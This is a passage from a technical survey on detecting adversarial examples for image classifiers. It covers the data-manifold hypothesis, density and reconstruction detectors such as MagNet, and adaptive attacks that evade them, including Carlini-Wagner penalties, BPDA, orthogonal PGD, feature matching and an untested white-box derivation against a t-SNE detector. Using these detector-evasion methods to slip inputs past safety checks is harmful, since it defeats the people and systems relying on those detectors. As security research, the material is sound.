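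*RedHerring Attack* (Rusert, 2025) uses the detector's output to trigger false alarms rather than to evade detection. The attacker adds words that set off the detector while the classifier stays correct, so that human moderators stop trusting the alarms. Averaged over classifiers, detection accuracy fell by 20 to 71 points, depending on the data set and which of three detectors was attacked. RDE was not one of the three. The attack used only the labels and scores returned by the classifier and detector, with the same kind of word-by-word search as TextFooler. An attacker who can query RDE's likelihood could use this kind of search to find words that make a misclassified text seem normal.

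## Whether adversarial examples lie off the data manifold

The density detectors described so far all assume that attacks push inputs away from normal data. The weaker form of this assumption is that the usual attacks happen to leave the data manifold, which would be enough to catch attackers who ignore the detector. The stronger form is that every successful attack has to leave the manifold, and a detector needs something close to this to catch an attacker who tries to stay on it. The weaker form has good support, at least for images represented as pixels, but the stronger form is false on toy data and doubtful on real images.

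### Pockets and tilted boundaries

Szegedy and colleagues compared adversarial examples to the rational numbers, which are vanishingly rare among the real numbers yet lie arbitrarily close to every one of them. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, turned the analogy into a classifier that labels numbers by their sign but gets every rational number wrong. A number drawn at random is almost surely irrational, so the classifier almost surely makes no test errors, even though every test number has misclassified numbers arbitrarily close to it. They objected that nothing explains why a trained network would learn such a rule.

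Adversarial examples for real networks don't seem to lie in isolated pockets either. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026), Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues searched for the nearest point on the decision boundary to each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, then for the nearest one in a direction perpendicular to the first, and so on for up to 50 directions. The distances grew slowly and smoothly, and the boundary mostly stayed close in the directions between those 50 as well. With ordinary training, the changes needed to reach the boundary only became noticeable to the eye beyond the fiftieth direction.

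Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) estimate in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that the natural images of one CIFAR-10 class vary in about 20 dimensions. Fifty perpendicular directions can't all fit into 20 dimensions, so if the estimate is right, at least 60% of their squared length, on average, points off the manifold.

Tanay and Griffin's own explanation is that the decision boundary extends beyond the data and can lie almost flat against them. Suppose that the data have variance 1 along one direction and $v_z$ along a perpendicular direction $z$, and that a linear classifier separates them along the first. Now tilt the boundary, so that the angle between its normal vector and the first direction grows from $\theta_1$ to $\theta_2$. For Gaussian data, the share of points whose label changes is

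$$\frac{1}{\pi}\left[\arctan\!\left(\sqrt{v_z}\,\tan\theta_2\right) - \arctan\!\left(\sqrt{v_z}\,\tan\theta_1\right)\right].$$

With $v_z = 10^{-6}$, tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° changes only 0.2% of the labels, so it barely affects test accuracy. But the distance from a typical point to the boundary is proportional to the cosine of the angle, which falls from 0.99 to 0.16, so the boundary is now about six times closer. The shortest way across it runs mostly along $z$, where normal data hardly vary. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues found that adversarial embeddings in CLIP had large components in low-variance directions, which is consistent with this account.

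### The dimpled manifold

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, describe how training could bring the boundary so close. In their account, the boundary first moves quickly towards the whole image manifold and stays close to it, then slowly develops shallow dimples that put each training image on the correct side. An attacker could then get a cat classified as guacamole with a tiny step perpendicular to the manifold, instead of moving along it to the nearest picture of guacamole. This would also explain why the perturbations look like noise.

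To test this, they approximated the manifold around each image with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from the code. They then ran three versions of PGD: an ordinary one, one that could step only along the manifold, and one that could step only perpendicular to it. Distances are in L2, relative to the ordinary attack:

| Data set | Dimensions: manifold / image | Steps along the manifold | Steps perpendicular to it | Along the manifold, if the gradient pointed in a random direction |
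|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 / 784 | 3.6× | 1.03× | 7.0× |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 / 3,072 | 6.2× | 1.01× | 4.9× |
| ImageNet | 3,584 / 150,528 | 5.7× | 1.02× | 6.5× |

An attack has to travel much farther when it is kept on the manifold, while leaving the manifold adds no distance. For comparison, the last column gives $\sqrt{n/k}$, which is how many times as far an attack confined to $k$ of $n$ dimensions has to travel if the classifier is roughly linear near the image and its gradient points in a random direction. The measured factors are about that size, and below it on MNIST and ImageNet. The PGD perturbations were no more perpendicular to the manifold than random vectors on MNIST and ImageNet, and only slightly more so on CIFAR-10.

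The experiment supports the weaker claim, but mostly because nearly every direction leads off a manifold that has far fewer dimensions than the image. That has little to do with dimples, though they may still be real. Bell (2024), in *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning*, still treats the dimple account as a hypothesis that needs more theory.

The attacks confined to the manifold also succeeded. On CIFAR-10 they needed a mean L2 change of 1.87, equivalent to shifting every pixel by about 8.6 on the 0–255 scale, where the usual L∞ budget for CIFAR-10 is 8. The changes looked meaningful, such as recolouring a plane to resemble a bird, but they were small enough that the picture could well still pass for a plane.

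### Adversarial examples on the manifold

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, built a data set whose manifold they knew exactly. They took the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts and shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated them at random. A differentiable program produces every image, so one can search for the point on the manifold closest to any given picture. For PGD examples, that point was almost always the original image, so the examples had left the manifold at nearly a right angle. They found a similar result on EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, where they approximated the manifold from each image's 50 nearest neighbours. Random noise would also have left the manifold at nearly a right angle.

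They then searched for adversarial examples on the manifold. For each class they trained a generative model with an encoder, which turns an image into a code $z$ of ten numbers, and a decoder, which turns a code back into an image. The attack changes the code instead of the pixels:

$$\max_{\zeta}\ L\big(f(\mathrm{dec}(z+\zeta)),\, y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\zeta\|_\infty \le 0.3 .$$

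Since the decoder was trained on only one class, its outputs should still belong to that class. The attack worked, though these adversarial examples were much harder to find than ordinary ones. A typical change removed the tail of a handwritten 8. *ManiGen* (2020) describes another attack that searches along the training data manifold without access to the classifier's parameters.

On-manifold adversarial examples are hard to detect because they count as normal data under the generative model. Stutz and colleagues regard them as ordinary generalization errors that the attack finds. As they raised the number of training images from 250 to 40,000, the test error and the success of on-manifold attacks fell together, while ordinary attacks succeeded about as often as before. More data would therefore leave fewer on-manifold examples, but some will remain as long as the classifier makes mistakes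 on natural images. The main weakness of the evidence is that some images decoded by the generative model weren't quite on the true manifold, most visibly for CelebA, a set of photographs of faces.

*Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer et al., 2018) used data whose manifold is known exactly. One class is a sphere of radius 1 in many dimensions, and the other is a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre. Networks trained on this task classified most random points correctly, yet most points lay close to a misclassified point on the same sphere. Because the data are spread evenly over each sphere, even a perfect density estimate would assign the misclassified point the same density as its neighbours, and a density-based detector could reject it only by rejecting every point on that sphere.

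The construction in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) shows how this can happen. In 500 dimensions, for example, a classifier could measure the length of only the first 400 coordinates and label a point "outer" if that length exceeds 1.03. It never misclassifies an inner point, since those have a total length of 1, and it misclassifies only a few outer points in a billion. A typical outer point has length 1.16 in the first 400 coordinates and 0.58 in the other 100. Shrinking the first part to just under 1.03 and stretching the second to 0.79 keeps the point on the outer sphere but changes the classifier's label to "inner". This moves the point by 0.25, which is less than the gap of 0.3 between the spheres.

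Gilmer and colleagues argue that typical points on the spheres must lie close to an error unless the error rate is extremely small. Errors that cover a given share of a sphere are farthest from the other points when they form a single round cap. On a unit sphere in 500 dimensions, a cap covering 0.1% of the surface is only about 0.14 from a typical point, while two random points are 1.41 apart. But the argument depends on how many dimensions the data have. On a sphere in 20 dimensions, the same cap is about 0.67 away. If natural images vary in only about 20 dimensions, geometry alone doesn't force on-manifold errors to be close to every image, and they have to be searched for case by case. The spheres are a counterexample to the claim that adversarial examples always lie off the data manifold, but they don't show how often that claim fails for photographs.

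The spheres also cause problems for detectors when there is no attack. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) notes that points on the outer sphere are generally closer to inner points than to one another. With radii of 1 and 1.3, an outer point is typically 1.64 from an inner point and 1.84 from another outer point, so a kernel density estimate on these coordinates assigns a normal outer point a higher density under the inner class than under its own.

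Making a classifier more robust may increase the share of successful attacks that lie on the manifold. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training removes the decision boundary's tilt along low-variance directions, so the remaining adversarial examples stay nearer the manifold. Shamir and colleagues expect a similar effect, because deeper dimples in the boundary lengthen the route perpendicular to the manifold. If so, a density detector would do worse on an adversarially trained classifier than on an ordinary one.

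### How much of image space belongs to each class

Salvatore and colleagues measured the dimension of the region that a network confidently assigns to a class. They started from random noise images and followed the gradient until the network gave the chosen class a probability above 0.9. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the resulting images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions and looked like noise to a person. The natural images of a class varied in about 10 dimensions by the same measure (the estimate of 20 above comes from a different measure).

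The figure of 3,060 needs some care, since the search started from noise, which already fills every dimension, and hardly had to move. But the short distance is more or less the finding, because near almost any image there is one that the network confidently classifies as a cat. Across 18 networks, those that withstood attacks better had class regions with fewer dimensions, though even the most robust had about 250.

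Results like these make the weaker claim almost certain to hold for ordinary networks, because nearly all of the space that a network assigns to "cat" is far from any photograph of a cat, and an attack that isn't constrained to the manifold will end up there. They don't show whether an attack could stay on the manifold if it were designed to.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns pixels, whereas the detectors in the previous sections measure density among features. A layer discards some of the information in the pixels. If a layer with 200 units reads a 784-pixel image, there are at least 584 directions in pixel space along which the features don't change, to first order. An altered cat image that is far off the manifold in pixel space can therefore have the same activations as a natural dog image, and no detector that reads only that layer could tell them apart. Two earlier results suggest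 that something like this happens in part. In one, CIFAR-10 adversarial examples usually had higher density than their originals, and in the other, adversarial digits landed among normal ones on the natural-only t-SNE map.

### Low density and abnormality

Even if adversarial inputs always differed from normal data, density could be the wrong way to measure the difference. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) took a generative model that computes exact likelihoods, trained it on CIFAR-10, and tested it on the house numbers of SVHN. The model assigned higher likelihoods to the house numbers. It needed on average 2.39 bits per pixel value to encode them, against 3.46 for CIFAR-10 test images, and fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. Over an image's 3,072 values, the difference is about 3,300 bits, which corresponds to a likelihood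 about $2^{3300}$ times as high.

In many dimensions, the region of highest density may contain no data. For a standard Gaussian in 200 dimensions, the density at the centre is about $e^{100}$ times the density at a typical sample, but practically no sample lands near the centre. A Mahalanobis score would give the best possible rating to an input whose features exactly match a class mean, although no real image has such features.

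Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, made a more basic objection, which holds even in one dimension. Density depends on the coordinates. If $y = g(x)$ is an invertible, increasing change of coordinates, then

$$p_Y(y) = \frac{p_X(x)}{g'(x)},$$

so stretching a region lowers its density and squeezing it raises the density. Let $x$ lie between 0 and 1, with 90% of normal data spread evenly over the lower half and 10% over the upper half. The density is 1.8 below 0.5 and 0.2 above it, and a detector with a threshold of 1 rejects everything in the upper half. Now stretch the lower half to cover 0 to 0.95 and squeeze the upper half into 0.95 to 1:

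| Input | Density in $x$ | Stretching factor $g'$ | Density in $y$ | Rejected in $x$? | Rejected in $y$? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x = 0.25$ | 1.8 | 1.9 | 0.95 | No | Yes |
| $x = 0.75$ | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2.0 | Yes | No |

The new coordinate contains the same information, but the detector now rejects the common inputs and accepts the rare ones. If $g$ is instead the cumulative distribution function of the data, every input has a density of 1 and the detector is useless. Le Lan and Dinh conclude that low density doesn't make an input anomalous unless one can justify the choice of coordinates.

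A density estimate made after a learned compression depends on how the compression distorts the features as well as on the data. The network in parametric t-SNE stretches and squeezes the features to preserve neighbours. Kernel PCA with a Gaussian kernel also distorts them, by an amount that depends on the kernel width. An invertible map at least keeps regions without normal data empty, so an input that is off the manifold in this strict sense stays off it. Compression doesn't preserve even that, because it sends many inputs to the same point, and an abnormal input takes on the density of whatever normal inputs land there.

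Such detectors can still be useful. Feature space is a better-motivated choice of coordinates than pixels, and the Mahalanobis detector did separate SVHN from CIFAR-10 in feature space. But a density score's success depends on the particular network and map, so the defender has to test it again for each new one.

Comparing two densities avoids the problem, since a change of coordinates divides both by the same factor and leaves their ratio unchanged. Miller, Wang and Kesidis (2017) built a detector partly on this idea in *When Not to Classify*. It models the density of deep-layer activations and scores an image using both the class it seems to come from and the class the network assigns it. However, a ratio alone can miss an input that is extremely improbable under every class, because the ratio can still be ordinary.

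### MagNet and reconstruction error

Another approach is to measure distance from the manifold directly. Meng and Chen (2017), in *MagNet*, train an autoencoder on normal images only. An autoencoder that has seen nothing but digits should rebuild a digit well and anything else badly, so the reconstruction error

$$E(x) = \|x - \mathrm{AE}(x)\|$$

serves as an estimate of how far $x$ lies from the manifold. MagNet rejects inputs whose error exceeds a threshold, which the defender sets from normal images alone. It also rejects inputs for which the classifier's output on $x$ differs too much from its output on $\mathrm{AE}(x)$. If an input passes, MagNet hands the rebuilt image to the classifier instead of the original, on the theory that rebuilding moves it back towards the manifold and removes small perturbations.

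The coordinate argument doesn't apply in the same form to reconstruction error, which isn't a density. But reconstruction error can still fail to reveal an adversarial change that is small compared with the error on normal images. The CIFAR-10 autoencoder of Shamir and colleagues compressed images heavily, and its reconstructions of normal images were off by an average L2 distance of 7.88, while their standard PGD attack needed a change of only about 0.30. If that change is perpendicular to the existing error and the reconstruction stays the same, the error rises to $\sqrt{7.88^2 + 0.30^2} \approx 7.89$, an increase too small to distinguish from the normal variation between images. An autoencoder that compresses less reconstructs normal images more closely, but is also more likely to reconstruct the adversarial pattern.

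Meng and Chen accepted that MagNet would fail against an attacker who knew all its parameters. To stop an attacker who knew the method but not the parameters, they had MagNet choose at random from a collection of autoencoders. In a second 2017 paper on detection, Carlini and Wagner trained their own autoencoders, searched for images that fooled the classifier and passed the checks on all of them, and tested those images on a MagNet defence they hadn't used in the search. The attack nearly always succeeded, with changes only slightly larger than those needed to fool an undefended network. Autoencoders trained on the same kind of data evidently rebuild images in similar ways, so keeping one of them secret gives little protection.

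Reconstruction error is also still used to detect AI-generated images, with similar problems. Some detectors pass an image through an image generator's autoencoder and flag a *low* error, because the autoencoder reconstructs the generator's own images unusually well. Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026), in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, used PGD to raise the error of generated images, changing each pixel by between 1 and 10 on the 0–255 scale. The AUC of all three detectors they tested fell substantially, although the attack wasn't designed for any particular detector. The altered images also worked against autoencoders that the attack hadn't used. An attacker facing MagNet has to do the opposite, keeping the error low while changing the class, which is probably harder. But an autoencoder is differentiable,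 so an attacker can use the gradient of the error either to raise it or to keep it low.

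## How an attacker who knows the detector evades it

An attacker can follow the gradient of an autoencoder's reconstruction error or of a density estimate. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner turned this into a general method, which expresses the detector as a penalty, adds the penalty to the loss of the C&W attack, and minimises the sum. They evaded all ten detectors they tested. The method works only if gradient descent can minimise the penalty, so a badly chosen penalty makes a weak detector look strong.

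### Adding the detector to the loss

The plain C&W attack minimises $\|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\cdot\ell(x')$, where $\ell$ falls until the classifier prefers the target class $t$. With a detector in place, the attacker adds a second term:

$$\min_{x'}\ \|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\cdot\left(\ell(x') + \ell_2(x')\right).$$

The term $\ell_2$ should be zero when the detector accepts $x'$ and otherwise grow with how strongly the detector rejects it. Its scale matters because the best value of $c$ is roughly one divided by the size of the loss gradient. If that size changes by several orders of magnitude during the search, no single value of $c$ is right throughout.

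The C&W loss uses logits instead of probabilities because the slope of the probability nearly vanishes when the network is confident. In a network with two classes whose logits differ by $m$, the leading class has probability $1/(1+e^{-m})$. The slope of this probability with respect to $m$ is 0.25 at $m=0$ but only about 0.00005 at $m=10$, while the slope of the logit difference is 1 everywhere.

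The same care goes into the detector's term. One of the ten detectors, by Gong and colleagues, was a separate network that separated natural from adversarial images, with a logit $Z_D$ that is positive when it rejects. Carlini and Wagner merged it with the classifier's logits $Z_F$ into one function with $N+1$ classes:

$$G(x)_i = \begin{cases} Z_F(x)_i & i \le N \\ (Z_D(x)+1)\cdot\max_j Z_F(x)_j & i = N+1 .\end{cases}$$

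As long as the classifier's largest logit is positive, $G$ outputs the extra class when $Z_D$ is positive and the classifier's own answer when $Z_D$ is negative. The C&W attack, run on $G$ as if it were an ordinary classifier, succeeded every time on MNIST, with a mean L2 change of 2.31 compared with 2.05 for the undefended network.

The same construction, used against Metzen and colleagues' detector on CIFAR-10, raised the mean change to the images from 0.169 to 0.227, which is still invisible. Crecchi and colleagues had cited that detector as making adaptive attacks significantly harder.

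The construction failed at first against the dropout score, which rejects an input when the network's output varies too much as random units switch off. When the attack used this score in place of $Z_D$, the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples. The score is a function of the probabilities, so its gradient varied too much for any $c$ to work. Carlini and Wagner then removed the score from the loss. They sampled several copies of the network, each with different units switched off, and minimised the sum of the copies' ordinary C&W losses. If every copy classifies the input as $t$, the output hardly varies and the detector accepts the input. This version succeeded 98% of the time, with a mean change of 3.68 on MNIST and 1.1 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 change was about five times the distance needed without the defence, but still imperceptible. If the evaluation had stopped after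 the first attempt, the detector would have appeared to catch most white-box attacks.

### The attack on the kernel density detector

For the density detector of Feinman and colleagues, the added term is

$$\ell_2(x') = \max\left(-\log \hat K(x') - m,\ 0\right),$$

where $\hat K$ is the kernel density estimate under the predicted class and $m$ is the median of $-\log\hat K$ over the training images. (Carlini and Wagner write $\epsilon$ for $m$, but it has nothing to do with the perturbation budget.) The term reaches zero once the adversarial example has a higher density than half of the training images. Any threshold strict enough to reject it would then reject half of the training images too.

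The logarithm keeps the gradient usable. Differentiating with respect to the feature vector $\phi$ gives

$$\nabla_\phi\left(-\log \hat K\right) = \frac{2}{\sigma^2}\left(\phi - \bar\phi\right), \qquad \bar\phi = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,\phi(x_i)}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = e^{-\|\phi-\phi(x_i)\|^2/\sigma^2}.$$

The point $\bar\phi$ is an average of the training vectors, weighted towards the nearest ones. Each descent step therefore moves the features towards nearby real members of the wrong class, and the pull gets stronger with distance. Without the logarithm, the gradient is also multiplied by $\hat K$. With one-dimensional training points at 0, 0.5 and 1 and $\sigma=1$, the gradient at 3 is 4.1 with the logarithm and 0.03 without it. At 6, the values are 10 and $5\times10^{-11}$.

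Carlini and Wagner ran the attack in two phases. The first was the plain C&W attack, which usually produced an example that the detector caught. The second started from that example and minimised the full objective, with its own value of $c$. To save computation, they estimated the density from 100 randomly chosen training points, under 5% of the total.

The attack produced MNIST examples that the detector accepted, at a mean L2 change of 3.81 instead of 2.05. The larger change hinders the attacker, because at 3.81 people begin to notice that someone has altered the digit. On CIFAR-10 the second phase was unnecessary, since the detector had already failed against the plain attack.

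Keeping the training data secret did not help either. In another test, the defender used 95% of the training data and the attacker built a separate density estimate from the remaining 5%. The attack succeeded with the same distortion. Both density estimates came from the same kind of images, so features that are typical under one are presumably typical under the other.

Carlini and Wagner also attacked two methods that used linear compression of the pixels. Hendrycks and Gimpel had noticed that adversarial images put unusual weight on the late principal components, the directions in which natural images vary least. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner traced this to the border pixels, which are almost always zero in natural digits and slightly above zero after an attack. They found no detectable difference on CIFAR-10.

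An attacker who knows the detector's rule can change only the first components and leave the late ones unchanged. Successful attacks on classifiers that use only the first components show that this works. The best of these fully connected networks used 25 components and was nearly three times as hard to fool as the one that used all 784, but it was still easier to fool than almost any ordinary convolutional network. Putting the same compression in front of a convolutional network added no robustness.

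### Gradients that mislead the attack

A defence masks its gradients if they are no use for finding adversarial examples. The examples still exist, so this protects only against attacks that rely on those gradients. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one 2018 conference that claimed white-box robustness and found that seven depended on this effect. They broke six of the seven completely and one partially. They identified three causes and a remedy for each:

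| Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|
| A step with no usable derivative, such as rounding | Run the real step forwards, but use the derivative of a smooth stand-in on the way back (BPDA) |
| Randomness in the defence | Average the gradient over many random draws (expectation over transformation, or EOT) |
| A long computation, such as an inner optimisation loop, whose gradients explode or vanish | Rewrite the problem in variables that avoid the loop |

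In the simplest use of BPDA, the defence cleans the image with some function $g$ before classifying it. Since $g(x)$ is close to $x$, the attacker takes the derivative of $g$ to be 1. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong at each step, but good enough over many steps to find an adversarial example.

A failed adaptive attack can be misleading, as happened with local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which scores an input by how its nearest neighbours are spaced. Its inventors added a LID penalty to the C&W loss, and the attack never succeeded. It could change the input by any amount, so it should always have succeeded eventually, and its failure meant that the search was stuck. Athalye and colleagues explain that the LID formula has a derivative, but only with respect to the distances to the current nearest neighbours. Moving the input away from them brings in other neighbours, so the derivative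 doesn't point towards a lower score.

Their own attack ignored the LID score and ran C&W on the classifier alone, set to produce high-confidence errors within an L∞ budget of 0.015. The classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 2%, and the detector passed 97% of the adversarial examples as normal, compared with 98% of unmodified test images. The detector had learned to recognise adversarial examples that only just cross the decision boundary. Because this attack succeeded without any knowledge of the detector, the earlier zero was due to the choice of loss function.

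Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples for Defense-GAN that lie on a generator's approximation of the data manifold. Defense-GAN replaces each MNIST image with the closest image that a trained generator can produce. The attack searched the generator's input codes for an image close to the original that the classifier got wrong. It succeeded every time, with a mean change 1.46 times as large as for an undefended network. Perfect projection onto the generator's manifold would have left these images unchanged, because the generator could already produce them. The actual defence projects imperfectly and moves them, so the attack failed against it. A second attack, using BPDA, succeeded against the actual defence 45% of the time.

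### Flat rejection regions

A density score can defeat gradient descent even if it wasn't designed to mask the gradient. In single-precision arithmetic, $e^{-104}$ rounds to zero, so an input more than about ten bandwidths from every training point gets a density of exactly zero and no gradient. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so it can follow a tiny gradient, but a zero gradient gives it no direction. An attack that ignores the detector can easily end up in such a region, and a second phase that starts there will not move.

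Computing the logarithm of the sum directly solves this. With $a_i = \|\phi-\phi(x_i)\|^2/\sigma^2$ and $a_{\min}$ the smallest of them,

$$\log\sum_i e^{-a_i} = -a_{\min} + \log\sum_i e^{-(a_i - a_{\min})},$$

and the last sum always contains at least one term equal to 1.

Taking the logarithm of the density doesn't help if the gradient has already vanished in the dimensionality reduction. Kernel PCA with a Gaussian kernel maps all inputs far from the training data to nearly the same point, so a small change to such an input barely moves its projection. The attacker can instead target the features that kernel PCA takes as input, or search along the line between a rejected image and an accepted one, which requires only the detector's decisions.

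### When fooling the classifier alerts the detector

The two goals of the attack can also conflict. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, argue that an attack that optimizes a weighted sum $L(x') + \lambda g(x')$ of the classifier's loss and the detector's score tends to keep using its perturbation budget on one goal long after reaching it. For example, an image might look far more natural than the detector requires and still get the correct label. They call this perturbation waste. A good $\lambda$ could prevent it, but the right value is unknown in advance and may change during the search.

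Their first remedy, selective gradient descent, drops the weighted sum. As long as the classifier does not output the target class, each step lowers $L$. Once it does, each step lowers $g$. But the two gradients often point in nearly opposite directions, and then each step undoes the one before. Their second remedy removes from each step the part that would affect the other goal:

$$\text{step direction} = \begin{cases} \nabla L - \dfrac{\nabla L\cdot\nabla g}{\|\nabla g\|^2}\,\nabla g & \text{if } f(x') \neq t \\[2ex] \nabla g - \dfrac{\nabla g\cdot\nabla L}{\|\nabla L\|^2}\,\nabla L & \text{if } f(x') = t .\end{cases}$$

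Suppose the classifier's loss has gradient $\nabla L = (1, 0)$ and the detector's score has gradient $\nabla g = (-0.8, 0.6)$. A descent step of length 0.1 along $\nabla L$ lowers the loss by 0.1 but raises the score by 0.08. Subtracting from $\nabla L$ its projection onto $\nabla g$ gives the corrected direction $(0.36, 0.48)$. A descent step of the same length along this direction lowers the loss by 0.06 and leaves the score unchanged, to first order. If the gradients were exactly opposite, the corrected direction would be zero and the method would stall.

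They tested both remedies on four published detectors. One plants patterns during training that attract attacks and then looks for the activations they cause (Honeypot). Dense Layer Analysis trains a second classifier on the activations of the first. The Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector compares the network's output with that of a twin that processes a transformed image. The fourth uses statistics of neighbouring pixels, known as SPAM features. The first three protect CIFAR-10 classifiers and the last an ImageNet one. The figures are the share of attacks that produced a randomly chosen wrong class and passed the detector, at a false-positive rate of 5% and with L∞ budgets on the 0–1 scale:

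| Detector | Best attack in the original paper | Selective, ε = 0.01 | Orthogonal, ε = 0.01 | Orthogonal, ε = 0.031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Dense Layer Analysis | at most 13% | 83% | 37.4% | 100% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency | at most 9% | 91.1% | 93.1% | 100% |
| SPAM features | 3% | not run | 98.8% | 100% |

At the larger budget, the orthogonal attack would still have succeeded 62% to 98% of the time even if the defender had rejected half of all normal images. The SPAM result is slightly weaker evidence than the rest because Bryniarski and colleagues rebuilt that detector, replacing its final stage with a small neural network.

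Orthogonal steps are not always better: the simpler selective attack succeeded more than twice as often against Dense Layer Analysis at the smaller budget. Bryniarski and colleagues warn against applying the orthogonal method blindly. Dense Layer Analysis is the closest of the four detectors to the t-SNE detector because it also learns from activations on natural and adversarial images, though it makes no map and estimates no density.

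Defenders can also train the detector on such attacks. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) treats this as a minimax game in which the attacker changes the image and the defender changes the detector's parameters. It approximates the game with iterative attacks such as PGD.

### Defences that had already claimed an adaptive test

By 2020 nearly every new defence came with an adaptive evaluation, compared with about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen defences from three leading machine-learning conferences, almost all of which already had adaptive evaluations, and got past every one with existing techniques. The original evaluations had mostly reused an attack that broke some earlier defence, or used a loss that didn't suit the new one.

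Five of the thirteen reject suspicious inputs:

| What the detector checks | Original result | After the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Whether random noise changes the logits | 71.4% of attacks detected | No attacks detected, classifier always fooled |
| Whether the output of a generative classifier is typical of its class | Even very large budgets left some accuracy | Every CIFAR-10 attack succeeds |
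| Whether transcribing part of a speech recording matches transcribing all of it | Adaptive attacks failed | Every attack succeeds; median change 46, against 41 with no defence |
| Whether an adversarially trained detector for the predicted class accepts the image | 30% accuracy under attack | 11% |
| Whether the image survives noise and yet lies near a decision boundary | Adaptive attacks mostly failed | 0% accuracy and no attacks detected on CIFAR-10 |

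The first detector works against standard attacks because PGD makes the classifier abnormally confident and C&W stops abnormally close to the decision boundary. Tramèr and colleagues evaded it by choosing a natural image $x_t$ from another class and minimising the distance between its logits and those of the altered image $x'$, $\|z(x') - z(x_t)\|_2^2$. This gives the altered image the confidence of an ordinary one. The detector caught only 17% of these examples, and a variant with several kinds of noise caught 10%. When they also averaged the objective over random noise, the detector caught none.

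Feature matching is an attack that aims for the internal activations of a natural image. It is especially effective against detectors that compute a statistic from features, because if the features match, every statistic computed from them matches too. Minimising the detector's own score had failed against the generative classifier, but matching a natural image's features at the layer on which the defence was built succeeded every time on CIFAR-10. The attack did not need to work through the defence's three networks and four scoring terms.

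However, feature matching would probably fail on a detector built over an adversarially trained classifier, because it is hard to push that classifier's logits to match those of another class.

Tramèr and colleagues also found loss functions that would have led even a perfect optimiser to a suboptimal attack. They call a loss consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack. The fourth detector had a second version with no separate classifier. Each class has a detector $h_i$, and the system assigns the label with the highest score, or rejects the image if that score is too low. The original adaptive attack maximised $\max_{i\neq y} h_i(x')$, the highest score among the wrong classes. Raising every detector's score by the same amount increases this loss but leaves the predicted class unchanged. Tramèr and colleagues instead attacked each wrong class separately and kept the best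 result, which cut the accuracy from 55% to 37% at a false-positive rate of 5%. This was the only one of the five detectors to keep much of its robustness, but 37% is below what ordinary adversarial training achieves.

In the fifth case, the original adaptive attack combined four loss terms, and it was weak partly because its version of PGD left out the sign operation. The cross-entropy gradient is tiny when a classifier is confident, so the attack succeeded only 8.5% of the time with cross-entropy, compared with 32% with a loss based on logits. Tramèr and colleagues dropped the combined loss, made a high-confidence adversarial example, and ran a binary search along the line between it and the original input for a point that passed both of the detector's checks.

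Tramèr et al. (2020) conclude that adaptive attacks can't be automated, and that AutoAttack, the standard automated test for classifiers, can't be applied directly to detectors. For any given attack, someone can build a weak defence that stops it, so a detector's success against an earlier adaptive attack is only a sanity check. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gives a reason to doubt strong claims even before testing them: the results reported for 12 of 14 published detectors would imply classifiers far more robust than any known.

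### A white-box attack on the t-SNE detector

Nothing in the t-SNE detector's design rules out this kind of attack. The objective below is an original derivation that applies Carlini and Wagner's method to the detector's published description, and no experiment has tested it.

Write $u_{l,c}(x) = g_{l,c}(h_l(x))$ for the map position that the mapper for class $c$ gives to the activations of layer $l$, and $s_{l,c}(x)$ for the kernel density at that position. Assume that the combiner, a support vector machine, uses a smooth kernel $k$, so that its decision value is

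$$S(x) = \sum_j \beta_j\,k\big(s(x), s_j\big) + b,$$

where $s(x)$ is the vector of all the densities, the $s_j$ are stored training examples, and the detector rejects when $S(x) > 0$. The attacker then solves

$$\min_{x'}\ \|x'-x\|_2^2 + c_1\,\ell(x') + c_2\max\big(S(x') + \kappa',\,0\big),$$

where the margin $\kappa' > 0$ places the result safely inside the accepted region. The chain rule gives the gradient of the new term:

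$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x} = \sum_{l,c}\frac{\partial S}{\partial s_{l,c}}\cdot\frac{\partial s_{l,c}}{\partial u_{l,c}}\cdot\frac{\partial g_{l,c}}{\partial h_l}\cdot\frac{\partial h_l}{\partial x}.$$

All four factors exist:

- $\partial h_l/\partial x$ is backpropagation through the classifier, which every attack in the original evaluation already used.
- $\partial g_{l,c}/\partial h_l$ is backpropagation through the mapping network. Training a parametric t-SNE map requires this derivative with respect to the weights, and the derivative with respect to the input comes from the same computation. If the detector used some other way of placing new points, the attacker could train a network to imitate the map and use it for the backward pass, as in BPDA.
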